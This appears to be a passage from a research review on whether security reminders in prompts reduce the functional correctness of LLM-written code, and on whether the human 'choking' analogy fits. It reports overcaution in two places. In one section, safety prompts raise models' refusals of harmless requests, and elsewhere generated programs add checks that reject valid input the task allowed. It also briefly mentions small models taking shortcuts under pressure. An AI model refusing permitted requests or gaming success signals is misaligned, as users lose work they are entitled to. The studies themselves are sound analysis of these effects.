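The wording is the easiest of the three to change. The BaxBench and SusVibes reminders mention only security, whereas Wu and colleagues' sentence puts the functional requirements first. A model reminded only of security may infer that the user would rather have a program that refuses too much than one that allows an attack. A reminder that mentions both aims makes clear that the user won't accept a broken program. If this explains the difference, a user could avoid much of the loss of correctness by adding a few words to the reminder.

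In one experiment, functional correctness fell even though the model was strong, could run code and was asked for both function and security. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, each attempted in five separate sessions. Functional correctness was 94.2% when the prompt concentrated on function and 88.8% when it asked for code that was both functional and secure. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. Out of 240 sessions, that is 13 fewer working programs and three more that were both working and secure, which is close to the ratio on BaxBench.

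The tasks don't require a choice between working code and secure code. SecGent, a system that the same paper proposes, used the same model and produced working, secure programs in 93.3% of attempts.

The two prompts differed in more than security, however. The function-focused prompt asked the agent to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, while the other asked for functional and secure code instead. Some of the 13 programs may therefore have failed because the agent was no longer explicitly told to check its work, not because the prompt mentioned security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a study of 400 web applications, avoids this problem by keeping the functional part of each prompt identical and changing only the security part.

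The loss of 13 sessions could also come from as few as three tasks, since the agent attempted each task five times. The security prompt also had little to improve. Without it, only 7.5% of sessions produced a program that worked but was insecure, compared with about 64% of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. If nearly all of a model's working programs are already secure, a prompt can't add many secure ones, so even a modest loss of function will look large beside the gain in security.

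Running each task five times shows how consistent the agent was. Under the functional prompt, it wrote a working, secure program at least once for 42 of the 48 tasks, and it succeeded in 208 of the 210 sessions on those tasks. Under the security prompt, it succeeded at least once on 44 tasks, and in 211 of the 220 sessions on them. The security prompt seems to have let the agent solve two more tasks while making it slightly less reliable on the tasks it could solve. The other two agent benchmarks can't separate these effects because they allow only one attempt per task.

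*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports a larger loss. It studies how insecure preferences that an assistant remembers from earlier conversations can affect the code it writes later. Adding explicit security requirements to the request considerably reduced the average rate of vulnerable programs, but it also lowered functional correctness by 15.9 points for ChatGPT and 6.0 points for Gemini. Storing the requirements in the assistant's memory instead lowered ChatGPT's correctness by 12.3 points and raised Gemini's by 1.2.

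These results come from July 2026, so large losses are not confined to models from 2024. But the requirements were meant to counteract bad preferences in the assistant's memory, and conflicting instructions may make the task harder than a reminder alone would. ChatGPT and Gemini also differed, so it is risky to generalise from one model, since a study of only Gemini with stored requirements would have found no loss.

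### The size of the loss over time

The table lists the changes from the three benchmarks and the Claude Code experiment in percentage points, roughly from the oldest model to the newest.

| Model | Tasks | What the prompt added | Functional correctness | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BaxBench | Generic reminder | −8.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BaxBench | Oracle reminder | −12.6 | +2.5 |
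| Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | Self-selection, on top of a generic reminder | −7.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SusVibes | Oracle reminder, on top of a generic reminder | −1.6 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Last Secure Code Benchmark | One sentence on function and security | −3.2 | +1.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Last Secure Code Benchmark | The same sentence | +0.5 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Last Secure Code Benchmark | The same sentence | +2.5 | +15.6 |
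| GPT-5.6-Sol | Last Secure Code Benchmark | The same sentence | −1.5 | +21.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 48 tasks in Claude Code | Request for function and security, in place of a request to verify function | −5.4 | +1.2 |

The losses generally get smaller, but they are hard to compare because no model appears on two benchmarks, and the tasks, prompts and agents changed along with the models. The joint rates are even harder to compare, because they also depend on how many insecure programs a model wrote to begin with.

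BaxBench has been public since 2025, and Von Arx and colleagues warn that benchmark tasks eventually end up in training data. This complicates what seems the simplest way to measure the change, which is to run today's models on the benchmark with its original three prompts. A newer model might do well with or without a reminder because it had already seen the tasks. To avoid this problem, Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which models write new scenarios, tests and attacks, and used it to produce 40 scenarios of varying difficulty. A person needs about 15 minutes to check each one, compared with about three hours to write one by hand. Running the three prompts on new scenarios like these, with several attempts at each, would give a fairer measure of how much the reminder effect has changed.

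Researchers could also separate the explanations by testing the same model with the BaxBench reminder and with Wu and colleagues' sentence, allowing it to run its code in only some of the attempts with each. If the loss of correctness disappeared with Wu and colleagues' sentence even when the model could not run its code, wording would be the main cause. If it disappeared only when the model could run its code, the reminder would still be causing mistakes, and the model would be fixing them.

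For now, the original drop in correctness is established only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing a program in one go, not for language models in general. That drop was large and grew when the reminder was more specific. Strong agents that can test their code and receive one short sentence asking for both function and security probably lose less than three points on average, and may lose nothing. Sonnet 5.5's result is a reason not to rule out a loss in such agents, although the missing instruction to verify may explain it. Larger losses remain possible when the security instructions are long, come with extra work, or conflict with something else in the context.

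The effect is also harder to study in strong agents because their losses are small. With 450 tasks and one attempt at each, a true loss of one or two points cannot be distinguished from no loss. Researchers who want to know what a reminder disrupts will therefore learn more from single answers or an agent's first draft than from its finished work.

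## Why reminded models write programs that fail

A benchmark gives the same failing score to a server that crashes on startup and to one that rejects a five-character password, though someone who asked for secure code might want the password rejected. Researchers therefore have to read the failed programs to learn how a reminder affects a model's programming.

Some programs will also start working, because two runs never give identical results. The change in the total is therefore a difference between two groups of tasks:

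net change in failures = tasks that go from passing to failing − tasks that go from failing to passing

As with the SusVibes transition matrix, a small net change can hide a lot of movement in both directions. The new failures can be of four kinds:

- Stricter behaviour: the program refuses something the tests need it to accept, and the refusal works as written.
- Omitted function: the program lacks part of what the task asked for.
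- Coding error: the program contains a plain mistake.
- Refusal: the model declines to write the program.

### Six lost servers

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, from October 2026, Pedro Farinha traced new failures to their causes one at a time. Farinha had written a manual of security requirements and wanted to know whether giving a model the relevant ones would make its programs more secure. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each of the 28 BaxBench scenarios three times, once with no reminder, once with the oracle reminder and once with requirements from the manual. A separate agent, which saw the task but not the tests, searched the manual for requirements that might apply, discarded the unsuitable ones and put the rest in the prompt, typically about 18 per task.

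Of the 28 servers, 26 worked without a reminder, 27 with the oracle reminder and 21 with the requirements. When the requirements were added, six tasks went from passing to failing and one went from failing to passing.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The server refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies | Stricter behaviour |
| It refused a login request with a field that the specification doesn't list | Stricter behaviour |
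| It required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test uses "pass1" | Stricter behaviour |
| It refused a request that didn't state its content type | Stricter behaviour |
| Its input check rejected every valid expression | Coding error |
| It used a hashing library that the test machine lacked | Coding error |

None of the six was an omitted function or a refusal, and none of the listed causes was a mistake in a server's ordinary work, such as storing a record or formatting a reply. Even the two coding errors involved input checking and hashing, which security requirements call for.

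In the login case, the specification gives a login request two fields, email and password. The test registers a user with a name, an email and a password, then sends all three again to log in. The prompt had told the model to reject unknown fields, so its server rejected the name and reported a failed login. The server from the run without a reminder ignored the extra field, passed the functional test and withstood every attack, so rejecting unknown fields was not necessary for security against the benchmark's attacks.

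Farinha blames the test for sending a field that the specification doesn't declare. But the specification is written in OpenAPI, which permits extra fields unless the specification's author forbids them, so the fault could also lie with the server for rejecting the field. Either way, the model could still write a login page, and it did what the prompt told it to do.

### How much is the fault of the tests?

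Farinha repeated the experiment with Claude Code and a newer model, Opus 4.7, in two frameworks. With the requirements, the number of working servers fell from 23 to 18 in one and from 24 to 19 in the other. The agent could run its code, but this helps little when the hidden tests use a card number that fails the standard checksum or require a log line without a timestamp. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark of shorter programming tasks, likewise notes that an agent that checks its work with its own scripts won't notice that its output differs from what the hidden tests require.

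Farinha then reran the agents' programs with more realistic test values: longer passwords, longer secret keys and valid card numbers. With the requirements, the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 16 to 20 in the first framework and from 17 to 19 in the second. Without a reminder, it stayed at 17 and 19. So the original test values had hidden a small gain in the first framework and created a small loss in the second. But Farinha chose the new values after seeing which tests the programs failed, so the recovery may look better than it would with values chosen in advance.

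A second experiment used 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge. With the requirements, nine tasks went from passing to failing and four went from failing to passing. But the programs still passed 267 of the 390 individual functional tests, only five fewer than without the requirements. A single failed test is enough to fail a task, so a small departure from the expected behaviour counts the same as a useless program.

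Farinha also examined 17 programs that had become secure but failed at least one functional test. Seven failed because they were stricter than the test allowed, four because the test relied on a detail that the task didn't state, four because the test machinery didn't run them properly, and only two because of coding errors. At least eight of these 17 tasks must already have failed without the requirements, since only nine tasks got worse. The breakdown therefore describes failures among programs written under the requirements better than it describes the loss the requirements caused.

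Strictness also counts as a failure only if a test checks for it. In one task, the agent had to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. When given the requirements, it wrote a function that rejected any n above 100,000, a limit nobody had asked for. The program passed all its tests because no functional test used an n that large.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Farinha designed the manual and the system that delivers it, was the only judge of the causes, and had an obvious interest in finding the tests at fault. Each task had one attempt per condition. In the first experiment seven tasks changed, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight. The two agent runs each lost five servers, but they used the same 28 scenarios and much the same tests, so they aren't independent confirmation.

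The good result for the oracle reminder was probably lucky too. In one of the agent runs, it reduced the number of working servers from 24 to 18. In BaxBench's published results, which cover all 14 frameworks, Opus 4.5 scores 86.2% on functional correctness without a reminder, 84.7% with the generic one and 80.9% with the oracle. The drop on that benchmark has shrunk since Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hasn't disappeared.

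### Checks that refuse too much

Some overstrict programs fail fair tests because they reject valid input. In the language-list task from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, an attacker hides a line break in a value meant for a header, which makes the server send an extra header of the attacker's choosing. Refusing line breaks is enough to stop this. Qwen3-Coder-30B's check also refused anything longer than a single language tag, although the task said that longer lists were valid.

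In another task, the program had to list the files in a directory. A prompt that included earlier successful answers as examples led one model to reject every path that started from the root of the file system. All five of its attempts passed the security tests, but only one worked. A third program had to allow redirects within example.com, but it refused music.example.com because its check mistakenly compared ".com" with ".example.com". Researchers who only count rejected inputs can't tell a coding error like this from strictness.

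Al Mamun and Uddin, who ran the study, built SecGent to avoid such losses. It tells the model to treat each weakness as a possible concern rather than a reason to change required behaviour, and it repairs programs that fail its own tests. Four of its five programs for the language-list task were both working and secure. Across all tasks, the repair stage turned 71 programs into working, secure ones, and 66 of these hadn't worked before. However, programs written without a request for security might have needed similar repairs.

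Adding security text to a prompt does not always disrupt a model's programming. Al Mamun and Uddin found that the effect depends on the model and the text. Sonnet 5.5 wrote working programs in 84.7% of attempts when the prompt contained only the task. This rose to 89.6% with a general security instruction and five CWE descriptions, but fell to 72.8% with examples of vulnerable and repaired code instead. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rate fell from 76.5% to 65.4% with the CWE descriptions. Irrelevant advice may be especially harmful. In one JavaScript task about converting untrusted data into objects, the number of working programs fell from 15 to 4 out of 20 when the prompt included advice about file paths, although other parts of the prompt had also changed.

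In Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 did worse with the prompt that mentioned security, but that prompt also left out the request to verify the code. The missing request now looks like a more likely cause of the loss than the mention of security, because the same model did better elsewhere with security text than with a plain prompt.

### What older models added

Earlier models also added protection that the task didn't need. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 150 programming tasks to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding the word "secure" to the request lengthened GPT-4's programs from an average of 17 lines to 22. Some of the additions were useful, such as turning off a debugging mode that could let a stranger run code. But sometimes the only protection the models added was error handling. When asked to copy a value from one variable to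 another, GPT-3.5 focused on hashing the value. If the second variable receives the hash instead of the value, the program no longer does the task.

Tony and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often called a method for some sensitive job, such as verifying a user's session, without ever defining it. Models also put "secure" in front of function names, which would break any test that calls the function by its original name. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a script that was automatically rewritten for security. The script worked by itself but no longer contained the function that the tests called. Another rewritten program had a type error and couldn't run, yet two code scanners and GPT-4o classified it as secure.

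In the study by Tony and colleagues, one author read each program and judged whether it was complete and did the task, but they ran no functional tests. By that standard, the word "secure" reduced GPT-3's acceptable programs from 131 to 123 but raised GPT-4's from 144 to 149. A reader could easily miss a check that refuses one valid input in twenty, so these counts are weak evidence that the additions did no harm.

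### Does each added instruction displace the others?

Perhaps any extra instruction, not just one about security, would do similar damage. Models miss more of their instructions as the list grows. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included only 68%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) adds that the strongest models in that experiment held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, five models received between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost no answer obeyed all of them.

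The result for 80 rules doesn't show that the rules interfered with one another. Suppose a model follows each rule 95% of the time, whatever else is in the prompt. The chance that it follows all 80 is:

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

To show interference, researchers have to measure how often a model follows the same rule alone and alongside other rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) did this for Python programs with a limit on the number of characters per line. When this was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other rules, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. The drop may have a simple cause, such as another rule that makes lines longer.

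Kutomanov ruled out such conflicts by using meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. A one-sentence security reminder seems unlikely to exhaust that capacity. Farinha's 18 requirements might more plausibly do so, since each demands far more than swapping a word.

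For the reminder effect, the main task matters more than the other instructions. Kutomanov cites an extreme case in which a rule about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy in school arithmetic from 93% to 27%. The losses in programming are usually much smaller. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models with style rules unrelated to security, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the branches in a function. With five such rules, the models wrote about 6% fewer working programs on average, though Claude 4 Opus wrote about 2% more on everyday tasks and 9% fewer on contest problems. With BaxBench's generic reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 15% fewer working programs. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but ordinary instructions evidently break some programs too.

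A limit on branches makes a program harder to write, so these losses could still be trade-offs. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tried to remove the extra difficulty. For each task a model had already solved, they took five features of its correct answer, such as its method, length or wording, and added them to the prompt as requirements. The model then attempted the task again, and the researchers graded only whether it solved the task. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded again 92.6% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini only 50.8%.

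Some loss was inevitable, because the researchers kept only the tasks that a model had solved the first time, and almost any change of wording will turn a few successes into failures. They checked the effect of rewording in mathematics with six smaller models. These models lost between 2% and 7% of their successes with a longer paraphrase that added no requirements, and between 9% and 14% with the requirements. The researchers did no such check for programming, so Claude's loss of about 7% might come from rewording alone, but GPT-4.1-mini's loss is far too large to be explained that way.

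The requirements were also a little harder to meet than they seem, because writing an answer of exactly the right length on purpose is harder than doing so by accident. In programming, a single requirement about length or particular words hurt the smaller models' performance more than one about method, the kind most like a security reminder. Even so, these results are the best evidence that instructions can disrupt work a model is able to do. They also weaken the idea that careful wording would prevent the loss, because in the mathematics tests, an instruction to put the correct solution first and the requirements second didn't reliably help.

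Qi and colleagues read 50 of the failed answers. Some contained faulty reasoning, while others had the right core solution but missed a unit or a boundary case. In mathematics, the models' attention mechanism also gave more weight to the words of the requirements in failed answers than in successful ones. This extra weight might have caused the failures, but a model might also attend to the requirements more often when its answer is already going wrong.

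### Does a safety prompt make models overcautious?

Security reminders might also make a model more cautious in general. If so, safety prompts should make models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found this in Qwen3.5-27B, which it tested on 200 unsafe requests and 250 that look unsafe but aren't. Adding a safety prompt raised the refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on the unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on the harmless ones.

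Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate better judgement from greater readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

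d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals distinguish better between unsafe and safe requests. A lower c means it refuses both more readily. For Qwen3.5-27B, the safety prompt raised d′ only from 1.34 to 1.50 but lowered c from 0.44 to −0.04. The prompt therefore mostly made the model readier to refuse.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern in 13 models. The average c was 0.30 when prompts gave priority to refusing and 0.55 when they gave priority to answering, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. More explicit prompts, such as those telling the model to refuse when unsure, also lowered c without reliably raising d′.

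These shifts can be modest. If c fell from 0.55 to 0.30 in a model with a d′ of 2.4, its refusals would rise from 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. The evidence is mainly about open-weight models, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though among the 13 models tested, each answered at most 30 different requests.

Refusals of this kind don't explain the lost programs, because Opus 4.5 wrote a server for all six tasks it lost in Farinha's first experiment. But the same distinction may apply inside a program. An input check should reject attacks and accept valid input, and a reminder could make it either better at telling them apart or just stricter. The check that allowed only one language tag was stricter, whereas a check for line breaks separates attacks from valid lists. To find out which change is more common, researchers could send each program many valid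 and malicious inputs and calculate d′ and c for its checks.

### Disruption, trade-off or faulty test

The kind of failure isn't enough to identify its cause. It also helps to know where the program failed and whether the task or the reminder gave the model a reason for the failure.

| New failure | Example | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses a value that the task doesn't mention and good practice forbids | The 11-character secret key | Fault of the test |
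| The program refuses something that the task explicitly allows | A list of several languages | Trade-off |
| An added protection contains a mistake | The check that rejected every expression | Trade-off |
| A part that every version needs is missing or wrong | A reply in the wrong format | Possible disruption |
| The model declines a harmless task | None of Farinha's six | Overcaution |

By this standard, the short secret key and the short password in Farinha's first experiment were faults of the test. The unknown field and the missing content type could be faults of the test or trade-offs, and the two coding errors were probably trade-offs. None of these failures is likely to be a case of disruption.

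A mistake in a shared part counts as disruption only if it becomes more common with the reminder after allowing for the greater length of secure programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on BaxBench would be the best ones to check. The model lost about 32 working programs with the generic reminder, far more than the six that Farinha examined. A weaker model that struggles with the basic server may also break parts that Opus 4.5 gets right.

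## Whether the human explanation fits language models

To explain the lost programs in the same way as the golfers' missed putts, one has to accept four premises:

1. The model has a practised routine for writing code, which runs without written deliberation.
2. A security reminder directs the model's processing to the steps of that routine.
3. This redirection causes the errors, and the extra work of making a program secure does not.
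4. The more skilled the model, the larger the loss.

The first premise is mostly right. The second doesn't fit the instructions in reminders, the third has little support, and most of the evidence contradicts the fourth. The fourth matters because it distinguishes the human effect from the harm any extra demand might do, as the comparison between the soccer players' two feet showed.

### A routine that runs without written working

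Current models can do a great deal without writing out their reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reported the same of early ChatGPT models, which solved most of a set of trick questions even when they had to give the shortest possible answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each correctly answered about 95% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with reasoning switched off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote working servers for more than half of the BaxBench tasks without a reasoning trace.

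The failed attempts on the Last Secure Code Benchmark look even more like habit. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model. The agents had no network access and the researchers had removed the original code, so the models must have learned it in training. But the agents fell back on this habit even while reasoning in writing at their highest setting, which counts slightly against the theory that deliberation disrupts habits.

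Models can also have a procedure they can't state. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a few examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. (CoT is short for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) Sometimes a model gave the right answer both after writing down the wrong rule and when answering directly. On a task with lists of numbers, this was 7.5 times as common as stating the right rule but getting the direct answer wrong. On a small artificial language, it was 3.6 times as common.

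The analogy is weaker when it comes to how the skill is learned. A golfer starts with a coach's rules and gradually stops needing them. Reinvestment is a return to those rules. A model learns from programs and from writing about programming during the same training, so it has no obvious rule-bound stage to return to. It may also lack a separate controller that could interfere with the routine. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing long chains of thought, and rejects the idea of a second system that takes over from intuition. If that is true of language models, a model that reasons about its code is using one practised routine alongside another.

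### What a reminder asks the model to attend to

The distinction between internal focus (on a movement) and external focus (on its effect) applies only loosely to language models. If writing a program corresponds to the movement and the program's behaviour to its effect, then a generic reminder such as Wu and colleagues' sentence encourages an external focus, because it describes the finished program, not how to write it. The constrained action hypothesis would then predict that the reminder does no harm and perhaps helps.

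Most reminders seem better described as adding a second goal than as directing an external focus. An external focus concerns the effect the performer already intends, such as the ball reaching the hole, whereas security is usually something further that the program has to achieve. A reminder about security is more like asking a golfer to hole the putt while keeping the ball off a damp patch of grass, which makes the putt harder without disturbing the stroke.

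More specific reminders come closer to naming steps. Farinha's requirements, for instance, included rejecting unknown fields in a request. But the model would otherwise have left that step out, whereas Beilock and colleagues' golfers had to monitor a stroke they were making anyway. The nearest equivalent for a model would be an instruction to report what each part of the program does while writing it, and reminders don't include such an instruction.

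The analogy might still hold, because a goal can lead someone to watch the steps. A person carrying a full cup of coffee, told not to spill it, may start watching their hand. Similarly, a model might respond to a reminder by working through its code line by line in the reasoning trace, but traces are poor evidence of such monitoring. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* described research in which cutting out half of a trace barely affected the model's performance. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for sentences that people find hard to process. This resembles human processing, but the model often wrote about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) even for simple sentences. A trace full of remarks about security therefore can't establish that the model was monitoring its code, or that the remarks changed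 the program.

### When written reasoning makes models worse

If attending to the steps of a task harms a model's performance, making it spell the steps out might too. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, using six tasks that people do worse when they deliberate or put things into words. They compared models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. The models date from 2024, so the figures below are mainly of historical interest.

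| Task | Example: direct answer → after written reasoning | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% correct | Worse in most models |
| Pick out a face seen before | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% correct | Lower in all six models |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 passes through the list | Slower in all three models |
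| Spot a logical inconsistency | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9% correct | Mixed, with some large gains |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | GPT-4o: 38% → 40% correct | No reliable change |
| Choose the best of four apartments | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 62% → 72% correct | Mostly better |

In the first task, the model saw 15 strings generated by an artificial grammar and had to say whether a new string followed the same grammar. Half of the new strings had one wrong letter. Liu and colleagues also report that o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. The 23-point drop within GPT-4o is the better measure because the 36-point gap is between two different models.

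The three failures to transfer have plausible explanations. People explaining a contradiction overlook the logic, but models are trained on a lot of formal logic and can use it when they reason. People can't hold dozens of facts about apartments in mind, while a model has them all in its context. People judge the tilted cups better by imagining the movement than by talking about it, and models probably can't imagine it. Liu and colleagues accept that their changes to the tasks could also explain the differences.

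Choosing tasks this way found cases where written reasoning made models perform worse. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and written reasoning, and no sample had as large an average drop in performance. So the human findings are a useful guide to where written reasoning may hurt a model. The researchers present them this way and explicitly don't claim that people and models work in the same way.

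The choice of tasks is a problem for the analogy with skilled movement, because nobody in these experiments had practised their task for years. The models learned each grammar from 15 examples, and the people who described a face were not experts in faces. The cup task comes closest to movement, and the human effect didn't carry over to models on that task.

#### Why the models got worse

The task with exceptions most clearly shows what went wrong. Each list had ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of them, and the license plate identified every vehicle exactly. The model received the correct label after each guess, so it only had to remember which plate went with which label. When GPT-4o answered directly, it had all ten right by the second or third pass. With written reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten even after 15 passes, which is the score it would get by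 relying on the one predictive feature.

When a stronger prompt told the model to match license plates, it did as well with written reasoning as without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deliberation had disrupted a routine, because the model was still deliberating. Before that prompt, it had been deliberating about the wrong feature. According to the theory, a golfer told to monitor the swing could not recover so easily.

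Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning's length separately from its content. Across 16 models and nine sets of tasks, models scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then had six of the models recite between one and eight Shakespeare sonnets, unrelated to the task, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Moving the model's own reasoning before the examples, so that it no longer came between the examples and the answer, recovered much of the loss.

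Distance was therefore part of the cause, but content also mattered, because on two sets of tasks real reasoning did more damage than even a longer recitation. Both could contribute when a security reminder makes a model write a long trace. Some of the loss might come from the amount of text between the specification and the program, regardless of its content.

#### Later models

Researchers don't seem to have repeated all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks on 2026 models. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a June 2026 survey, still relies on the original findings to advise on when written reasoning may do harm. Related tests have had mixed results. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which includes tasks such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B was shown four examples and scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that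 extended reasoning helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right.

*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) is closer to security because it tests whether agents meet requirements the user never stated. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.5. On the law school questions, by contrast, reasoning clearly helped. GPT-5 got 38 right only with reasoning and three right only without it.

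Images are still difficult to reason about in words, but trying to do so no longer clearly lowers accuracy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of visual tasks rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% with the most reasoning, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve. However, accuracy that starts at 2.4% can hardly fall, so this can't rule out the kind of harm that Liu and colleagues found with faces.

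Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning generally overrides what a model has absorbed automatically. They had models pair words with social groups and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. Reasoning made no reliable difference for Gemini or Llama. It also didn't weaken associations without social content, such as the negative associations of the word "cause", as it should have if it suppressed automatic associations in general. Perhaps reasoning increases the effect of the models' training against prejudice, which would be a much narrower effect than a conflict between conscious and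 automatic control.

#### Is there a direct test?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies reinvestment or explicit monitoring theory to language models by name. The closest borrowed idea is overthinking. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the word for reasoning that runs so long that performance drops, and mentions "analysis paralysis" in agents that make their plans more complex without acting. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks, but these were specially constructed because standard arithmetic tests showed no such drop. Both papers describe too much deliberation of any kind, whereas explicit monitoring theory attributes the harm to attention to the movement itself. Under that theory, a golfer may think for a long time about the slope without harm.

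Other studies have put models under something like pressure. *Under Pressure* (2026) found that small models took more shortcuts when the prompt presented visible success as the only goal. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, after critical prompts, analysed hard problems without giving a final answer. Neither result is much like choking. A golfer who chokes tries to hole the putt and misses, rather than taking a shortcut or leaving the attempt unfinished.

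### Is redirection needed to explain the errors?

The simplest rival explanation is the extra length of secure programs, and one can estimate how much that alone would cost. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per token, a program that is *k* times as long works with probability:

*p*ᵏ, where *p* is the probability for the original length

Vero and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's working secure programs had 3.5% more tokens than its working insecure ones. It wrote working programs 53.6% of the time without a reminder, so the expected rate for the longer programs is:

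0.536^1.035 ≈ 0.524

That is a loss of 1.2 points, compared with 8.1 points with the generic reminder. This seems at first to favour redirection, which could explain the remaining 6.9 points.

But the 3.5% figure comes from comparing secure with insecure programs, and a reminder may make a model write more than security requires. If reminded programs were 26% longer, length alone would explain the whole loss. This is plausible, because the word "secure" lengthened GPT-4's programs by 29% in tests by Tony and colleagues. Security checks may also be harder to write than ordinary code, in which case a smaller increase in length would explain the loss. To test this, researchers would need to compare the length of Claude's programs with and without the reminder, including the programs that failed.

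The failures that researchers have traced also support the extra-work explanation, because most involved a check the model had added or made too strict. Mistakes in the shared parts of a program would support the redirection explanation only if reminders made them more frequent, because they are already common without them. Vero and colleagues read 20 programs by OpenAI's o1 that didn't work and found that the model often got routine matters wrong, such as response codes, file handling and server startup settings.

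The best evidence for interference is still Qi and colleagues' experiment, in which the added requirements took little extra work. But those requirements were about things like length and wording, so the result suggests that instructions can interfere with one another or with the task in general. It does not particularly support the idea that the model had started to monitor a practised routine.

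### Do more skilled models lose more?

On BaxBench, the generic reminder cost Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.1 points and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 only 1.5. Losses in points are hard to compare between a model that starts at 53.6% and one that starts at 86.2%, because the second has fewer tasks near the limit of its ability. Odds allow for this better:

odds = share of working programs ÷ share of failures

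The reminder multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by 0.72. With the same effect on its odds, Opus 4.5 would have fallen by 4.3 points, nearly three times its actual loss. The same calculation for the oracle reminder gives a loss of 7.2 points, compared with an actual loss of 5.3. So both reminders affected Opus 4.5, the stronger model, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the difference was fairly small for the oracle reminder.

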